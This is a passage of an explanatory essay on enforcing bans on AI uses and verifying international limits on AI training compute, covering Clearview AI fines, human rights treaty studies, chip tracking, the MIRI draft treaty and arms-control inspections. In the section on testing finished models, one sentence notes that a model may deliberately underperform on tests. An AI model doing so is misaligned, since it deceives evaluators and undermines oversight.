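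Fines can also be hard to collect from a private company based abroad, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The American firm copied billions of photos from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them by face. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking EU data protection law. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. There is no sign that Clearview has paid these fines, which total nearly €96 million. It has no office in the EU and says that EU law doesn't apply to it. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine against it in 2023, but a higher tribunal restored the regulator's jurisdiction in 2025.

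Regulators have more power over Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used the tool illegally. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands not to use it, and said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. Scraping photos for such a database now also breaches Article 5, which raises the maximum fine for a large company but doesn't make a fine easier to collect in New York.

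### Proving secret surveillance

Bridges saw the van, and the Moscow police told Glukhin how they had found him. Many people under surveillance get no such clue. Courts usually want a claimant to show some personal harm, and the defendant holds the evidence. A regulator can demand documents, but it needs a reason to do so.

The European Court of Human Rights has relaxed this requirement for secret surveillance. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a journalist challenged Russia's system for intercepting phone calls without proving that anyone had listened to his. The judges accepted the claim because the law could affect any phone user and Russian courts offered no effective way to challenge it. The US Supreme Court was stricter in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), rejecting a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued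 couldn't show that interception of their communications was certainly impending.

The *Zakharov* approach would solve only part of the problem for a ban on AI uses, because it helps people challenge a law that authorises secret surveillance. If the law already forbids the practice and the police do it anyway, there is no such law to challenge, and the resident still has to prove that it happened. In *Glukhin*, the judges inferred that the police had used facial recognition. Russian law didn't require the police to record their use of it or tell the person concerned, and there was no other good explanation for how they had found Glukhin so quickly. If a person was watched but never arrested, a court would have much less evidence from which to draw that inference.

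Data protection law gives people the right to ask what data an authority holds on them, but police can delay or refuse an answer to protect an investigation, and companies can plead trade secrecy. Insiders may be a better source, and the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Public-interest lawsuits like the one against SyRI also help, because claimants only need to know that a system exists.

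### Do human rights treaties change what governments do?

A few court victories don't show whether a rule changes the conduct of governments in general. Bans on AI uses are too new for anyone to study this. The closest evidence comes from studies of human rights treaties on matters such as torture and unfair trials, and the early results were discouraging.

Hathaway's finding that ratification often goes with worse ratings than expected is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hathaway reported ten tests for UN treaties and their optional provisions, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women in parliament. Only two gave statistically significant results, both pointing to worse conduct. The result for the Genocide Convention appeared only when Hathaway controlled for lasting differences between countries, and the result for the torture convention appeared only without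 those controls. Among full democracies, ratifying some of the treaties went with better ratings. Hathaway's better-supported finding is that no treaty reliably went with improvement.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year on a five-level scale of political imprisonment, torture, disappearance and murder, and counted how many of six main UN human rights treaties it had ratified. They also counted the international NGOs in which its citizens were members. More treaties went with more repression, and more NGO links went with less. Their model gives these chances that an otherwise average state falls into "widespread repression", the middle level of the scale:

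| | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy, no NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |

They call this a "paradox of empty promises". Like Hathaway, they think governments often ratify treaties to get credit for doing so, but they add that activists can then use the promise to press for change.

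The evidence for the treaty half of the paradox is weaker than the table suggests. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, the link between ratification and repression shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The link with NGOs remained, but the NGO count includes international NGOs of every kind, so it may partly measure how open a society is. Controls for democracy, trade and income reduce that concern but don't remove it.

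The ratings are also a problem, because human rights monitors' standards can become stricter everywhere over time. A country whose police behave exactly as before will then seem to get worse, just as more countries are joining treaties. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked for a different possible bias, whether the US State Department, their main source, wrote more about torture once a country had ratified the torture convention. They found no consistent increase in a sample of 15 countries. The political scientist Christopher Fariss adjusted the ratings for the stricter standards and found a *positive* relationship between ratification and respect for human rights.

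### States choose which treaties to join

Hathaway's caveat that governments with bad records may be keener to ratify applies to all these comparisons, but a treaty can also look more effective than it is. If a government had already decided to reform its prisons when it ratified, the improvements would be credited to the treaty even though they were coming anyway. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* therefore treats joining and complying as linked decisions. A government with effective courts may expect them to hold it to its promise when it decides whether to join.

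Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to deal with this by estimating how much each state wanted to join treaties in the first place, then comparing states that had joined with similar ones that hadn't. He adapted a method that political scientists use to infer US legislators' positions from their votes, as The Monkey Cage's *Do human rights treaties work* (2013) explains. Duck of Minerva's *Human Rights Treaties are Like Virginity Pledges, Part Deux*, a post correcting its author's earlier, gloomier summary, reports that Lupu found no evidence of treaties making things worse. That finding doesn't show that treaties help.

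In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) makes the best-known case that human rights treaties help, but agrees that foreign governments rarely enforce them. Any effect comes from inside the country, where a treaty can put an issue on the government's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organise.

In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) expected human rights treaties to matter most in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, where the political future is unsettled. The reasoning was that people organise if they have something to gain and a reasonable chance of success. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question, while protest in a stable dictatorship is dangerous and probably futile. The statistics broadly matched this expectation, as ratification was associated with improvements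 in civil rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture, especially in the middle group. Simmons also studied campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel, and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia, to see whether people had used the treaties.

A promise can have consequences even when a government makes it cynically. Simmons recounts that the government of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet ratified the torture convention, and that a generation later other governments used it to hold him to account. Simmons concedes that no single indicator or story settles the question, but calls the evidence as a whole "pretty compelling".

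If this explanation is right, treaties that ban AI uses such as surveillance may be less effective. People can't organise against surveillance they don't know about, and a stable democracy with good police technology isn't the kind of country where Simmons expects treaties to have the most effect.

### Do periodic reports help?

Under the torture convention, each government reports on its own record every four years, and a committee of experts questions its representatives and publishes recommendations. Governments have a strong incentive to make their records look good in these reports. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tested the procedure with data on 154 parties to the convention between 1988 and 2014.

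They had to separate the effect of reporting from some governments' greater willingness to report. For each year, they estimated how likely a country was to go through a review, given its wealth, institutions, past conduct and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to countries that did something unlikely by that estimate, such as reporting when they weren't expected to. This balances the comparison only on the factors they measured.

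A single review had little clear effect, but each additional review was associated with a human rights score about 0.235 standard deviations higher two years later. Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 standard deviations in the year after its 2004 Orange Revolution. The estimate could be wrong if reporting countries had advantages that nobody measured. An unmeasured advantage of a little over 0.1 standard deviations would make the result statistically insignificant.

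NGOs probably supply much of the pressure. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee received an average of more than five "shadow reports", alternative accounts from NGOs and national human rights bodies, for each government report. In a companion article, *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019), Creamer and Simmons describe other ways reporting could help, such as officials learning from the process and the committees developing the law. These would still work if a government's report was evasive, though a committee can hardly advise on an AI system it doesn't know about.

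Many governments don't report on time. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never submitted their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 had at least one later report overdue, so 62 parties, or 38%, were behind. The committee had given some of these 62 a new date, partly to manage its own workload. Creamer and Simmons also found that autocracies report about as readily as other governments but often whitewash their records, while new democracies report less often but more candidly.

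The committee has begun to review some countries that never sent a first report, which at least prevents a government from avoiding scrutiny by not reporting.

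## How would a prohibition on AI capabilities be verified?

Nobody can tell from outside a data centre how capable the AI systems inside it are. Even the developers can't reliably predict what a system will be able to do before they train it. Most plans for verifying a capability prohibition therefore rely on monitoring the compute used for training, which is easier to measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that compute is an "available proxy". The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.

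Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds. Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them, withhold them and find large collections of them, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies, at least at first.

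### Counting compute

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer has 16,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a common unit. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they use 40% of their capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would do 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These numbers are illustrative, and a verifier would do the same calculation with real ones.

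*Compute accounting* uses this sum to rule out a banned run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of everything its chips do. Verifiers check the register, then work out whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a violation. The standard can be very demanding. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer in the example would have to account for 98% of its chips' work, because the other 2% would be enough for a run at the limit.

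Counting the world's chips is even harder. If there were 10 million chips and verifiers had lost track of 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days, six times the compute of the developer's run.

The actual stock is larger. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In July the New York Times reported an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million chips in data centres, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The first figure measures computing power and the second counts chips, and the two differ because newer chips are faster. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the roughly 800,000 Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. A register that listed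 only the number of chips would not show this difference in computing power.

The stock is also growing quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A 1% error therefore hides more compute every year.

Many chips are already missing from the legal records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, in breach of US export controls. The smuggled chips presumably belong to many owners who couldn't easily combine them, but 660,000 H100-equivalents working together at 40% of capacity could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. For a treaty register to be complete, China would have to declare these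 smuggled chips.

### Correct and complete declarations

The IAEA has a similar problem with nuclear material. Its inspectors check whether a state's declaration is *correct*, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is and nobody has diverted it. They also try to establish whether the declaration is *complete*, meaning that the state has no undeclared nuclear material.

Checking whether a declaration is correct is mostly bookkeeping. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. But equipment installed in declared facilities can't show what happens in undeclared ones. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found its declared material in order, while the government was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at the site they were inspecting. The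 IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. As of June 2025, 144 states allowed such inspections.

Bookkeeping is also limited by measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without anyone making an obvious mistake. Counting the world's chips raises the same problem, because the missing 1% could be enough to break the ban.

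Chips differ from uranium in ways that both help and hinder verifiers. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a chip that trained a banned system looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. However, an advanced chip factory is extremely hard to build in secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division between checking declared work and looking for undeclared work. Verifiers check declared work by confirming that developers produced their models as they claimed and that those models have the required properties. They look for undeclared work by confirming that known data centres have no unexplained chip time and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

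### Finding the chips

A full system would follow chips from the factory to the finished model:

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts at the factory | How many new chips exist | Older chips and unknown factories | The factories are known, but states have no agreed procedure |
| Register of owners and sites | Who should have each chip, and where | Chips that owners hide or smugglers move | A written register could start soon; remote location checks need more work |
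| Declared data centres | Whether the listed chips are there | Small or scattered groups of chips | Yes, if owners let inspectors in |
| Checks on what chips are doing | Whether the declared work is the real work | Anything on undeclared chips | Mostly prototypes |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Whether a suspicion is right | Sites that nobody suspects | Yes, if states agree to them |
| Tests of finished models | Some of what a known model can do | Hidden models and hidden abilities | Partly |
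| Intelligence | Signs of undeclared sites and projects | Most details of the computing | In use, with uneven results |

The narrow supply chain would make verification easier at the factory. Besides TSMC's near-monopoly on manufacturing, Nvidia designs most AI chips, two or three companies dominate the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the production line and follow them to a data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides some precedent, since it let inspectors at former missile factories weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a missile. China's growing chip industry makes the count harder, though Scher and colleagues still think it is feasible.

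Factory counts don't cover chips that are already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. This seems right, since a developer needs only enough chips for one run. The problem may therefore persist even if, as Epoch AI expects, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total stock.

A register therefore has to include the old chips and keep up with sales. Remote location checks could help. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

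*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this the best remote method. It finds that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost, but that they have significant shortcomings that deserve more attention. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. Each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

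Governments can also track chips without the owner's consent. In 2025 US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to see whether anyone was diverting them to China, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Hidden trackers may catch smugglers, but they wouldn't reassure China about chips in the United States. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Inspectors would therefore do most of their counting in the United States.

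Data centres are easier to find the more chips they hold. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

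### Checking what the chips are doing

A developer can still break the rules in a declared data centre. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (*inference*). Verifiers need to tell training from inference, preferably without reading the developer's code or its customers' messages.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of them technical:

- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips have done.
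- Devices on the network cables could copy the data that passes between chips, so that verifiers can compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much work the chips have done in total, so that verifiers can see whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

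Repeating some of the work makes the technical evidence more convincing. If a developer says that its chips spent a week training a certain model, verifiers can choose a small part of that training, rerun it with the same code and data, and see whether they get the same result. They need a place to do this that both sides trust and that won't leak the code. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order", although rival states might manage it by building and guarding a small data centre together.

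A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. With current methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could still serve users efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could set this up with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. But new training methods might need less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also calls it an open question whether quick checks of this kind could be strict enough, and its author knew of no prototype that was.

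Engineers have begun to build parts of such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware firm with an obvious interest in the subject, describes two projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network devices with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's project may be more informative, because a check that works when everyone cooperates might fail against a hostile government. Amodo's single rack is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

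Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", and say that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. If three checks each have a 30% chance of missing a secret project, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all depend on finding someone who knows about the project and will talk. A government that staffs the project with loyal people could defeat all three at once, so the chance that they all miss it might be closer to 30%. The technical layers don't share that weakness, but they can only cover chips that verifiers have already found.

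### Inspections, tests and intelligence

Inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff and examine equipment would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. That sounds plausible for a large declared data centre, but it assumes that inspectors know where the training is taking place. States may also refuse such access because of what it would reveal to a rival.

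Testing finished models is the most direct way to check for a prohibited capability. Before trusting a result, verifiers must know that they tested the right model, that neither side learned the other's secrets, and that the test measures what it should. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that can run code both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Developers could use this to prove that the model under test is the one they trained or deployed. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could keep out a determined state, and they regard the science of testing as immature. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it is deliberately underperforming.

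Another drawback is that a test can show that a model is dangerous only after someone has built it. Verifiers could test unfinished versions during training, but they would again need to know about the run.

Intelligence gathering is the only way to look for undeclared projects without permission. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and analysts can track purchases of power equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that such methods can show the broad shape of another state's investments but reveal little about what its computers are doing. Intelligence is also hard to share, because an agency may be unable to say how it knows about a secret data centre, and other governments then have to decide whether to believe it.

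### How soon could it work?

The three main studies differ on how soon verification would be possible. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon, although most of the methods need years of research. Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think the verification layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

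Most of the disagreement is about access. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to do by hand what the technology can't do yet. Harack and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that the treaty covers even this work. Under these assumptions, inspectors can't simply enter data centres and look. Their plan would instead put special verification devices in data centres, and would need a shared data centre that every party had checked. Even with five years of work, they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, which are mobile and secret.

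The studies share authors, so they are less independent than they look. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted Scher, Brundage, Baker, Harack and others, and still found no consensus on checks built into hardware. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it couldn't be done at all.

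According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The petition says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reported.

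In November, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers human oversight, technical proofs and checks built into infrastructure, and says that these methods vary in maturity. The Chinese government may be more likely to accept a design that Chinese experts helped to write than one from Oxford or California.

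### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The MIRI draft shows what all this might look like as law. It sets these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

A technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

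The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in less than two days. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a system dangerous. They don't try to recall existing models, many of which anyone can download. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from substantially improving those models.

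Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. Running at half capacity in a fast, low-precision mode, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stayed under the chip limit could therefore do some unmonitored training, but forbidden training would take a very long time.

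States would have 120 days to find all such groups of chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't keep working chips by reporting them as broken. Factories that the technical body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

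For a training run between the two main limits, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The developer would have to give them supervised access to its data, but they couldn't take any of it away. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

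The draft also requires continuous checks on how all declared chips are used. If the technical body can't get enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This concession might make the agreement acceptable, but it would weaken it where secret work is most likely.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Its decisions would generally need consensus, so either country might be able to block an inspection when it was the suspect, although each could still use its own intelligence services.

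The weakest point is probably the search for small sites. Running at 40% of capacity, about 320 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and Scher and colleagues aren't confident that states could find a hidden group of that size. They admit that even the 16-chip rule would be challenging to enforce, and they rely on sales records, police work and insiders to help. Those tools may work well against a private company that hides chips from its government, but they are much less useful if the government itself is hiding them.

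### Better algorithms and fixed limits

A fixed compute limit also becomes less strict over time. Developers keep finding better ways to train, so the compute they need for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, this would be the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today:

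| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ |

Before the end of the fifth year, anyone with 16 H100s could train such a model in a week without telling anybody. By then, a developer staying just below the upper limit would be building far more capable systems than the drafters had in mind. Lowering the limits would help for a while, but verifiers would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether monitoring home computers is possible, and think it would be wrong even if it is.

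Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a similar discovery stayed secret, verifiers could go on enforcing a compute limit that no longer did much to restrict capabilities.

Training compute would be an imperfect measure of ability even without new algorithms, because a company can get better results from a modest model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. The hardware for this is improving especially fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Baker and colleagues point out that even if states could verify beyond doubt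 that a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations, they would still need a separate argument that this makes it safe.

Inference is a particular problem for the MIRI draft, which concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues wrote in the draft that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That assumption now looks out of date, since less than a year later the "Pacing the Frontier" petition was about AI that automates AI research. Such research can run on declared chips with approved models, and verifiers would have to distinguish it from ordinary programming. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking for this is much harder than checking for training, but the conference version they published in July 2026 kept the claim that their plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented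 today".

The draft deals with better algorithms by banning research into them. It would forbid or control work on more efficient general-purpose training, training across scattered sites and faster AI chips. Cameras and power meters can't do much to detect this research, so verifiers would have to monitor people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But more people could break the rule as the necessary compute falls, and the drafters estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

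## Why is intrusive inspection hard for states to accept?

The MIRI draft would have American and Chinese officials walk through each other's data centres and question each other's researchers. Governments usually refuse that kind of access, sometimes even when they have no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the access needed to prove compliance often exposes weaknesses that a rival could exploit, so a deal is possible only where a state can prove compliance without revealing too much.

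### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would catch cheating at once, so neither state would need to trust the other. But they would also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain why rivals don't agree on whatever outcome an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman think is incomplete because a state can always let the other side look.

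In one model, state A worries that state B will build a weapon. B can stay closed, which leaves A to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors. In each period, B can secretly try to arm, at some cost and with some chance of success. Inspections make A more likely to notice, but they also increase what A could gain by attacking or building up its own forces.

The condition for B to keep its promise is fairly simple if we ignore the lower value that states place on future benefits:

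[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that B's attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding a race or a war, which is the most A can offer B as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

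Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. The right side is then 5, and B keeps its promise if A would detect at least 38% of attempts. If B could arm faster, raising λ to 0.3, A would have to detect 71%.

This gives a minimum level of monitoring, τ_min. There is also a maximum, τ_max, above which A would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. If A became dangerous to B once it could detect 50% of attempts, the deal would work in the first example and fail in the second.

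If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that enough inspectors could detect any cheating, which is doubtful for AI. Nobody knows how to find every small group of chips, or a better training method that a few researchers keep to themselves. An AI agreement could therefore fail because inspectors might miss cheating, even if inspections exposed no other secrets.

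### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races in three settings. These races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. It had stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

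Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could check the limits. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to be let in. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

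The trade-off became milder in one Cold War case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

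There is good evidence that governments worried about spying, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. Before the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Officials can use security as an excuse, and outsiders may not be able to tell when they are doing so. New leaders may be more willing to question such excuses. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic political change can make arms control possible.

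By this reasoning, a very large data centre is like a battleship, because other states can see it from outside. The work on its chips is more like aircraft production, because permitted and forbidden work look alike. States might therefore accept limits on the number or size of data centres well before they accept limits on the work done inside them.

### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument over the number of inspections took place in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions from far away but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about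 how much uncertainty to accept.

The earlier American numbers did have some technical basis. Arthur Dean, a US negotiator, explained it in a letter that the State Department published as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The Americans wanted to inspect one in five unidentified events, a ratio that was itself a judgment. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year and American scientists up to 100, which gave between 12 and 20 inspections.

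Better instruments then let the Americans ask for fewer inspections. Dean says he told a Soviet minister in late 1962 that the number would be nearer to eight or ten. Khrushchev got the impression that Dean had suggested two to four, and wrote to President Kennedy in December offering two or three. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that there had been a misunderstanding. By February the United States was asking for seven, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, but the Soviet offer didn't change.

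The difference between three inspections and seven could have mattered. Suppose a country had 60 unidentified events in a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would have a 47% chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have a 23% chance. Dean also objected that with a quota of two or three, the Americans would always want to keep one inspection in reserve. After using one, they would face a great debate over using another, so in practice they would have only one.

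Khrushchev said the West wanted to send spies. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the way to a site, and promised not to use the inspections to search for other information. But Burr and Montford report that American officials had long seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society, so the suspicion had some basis. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and precautions on the way to a site would have done little to prevent that.

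On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer altogether, according to an *Editorial Note* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections weren't necessary. It greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't ban underground tests, and both countries kept using them to develop weapons. An AI treaty could have a similar gap if it covered large visible data centres but left out whatever needed inspectors.

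### The inspection that nobody has requested

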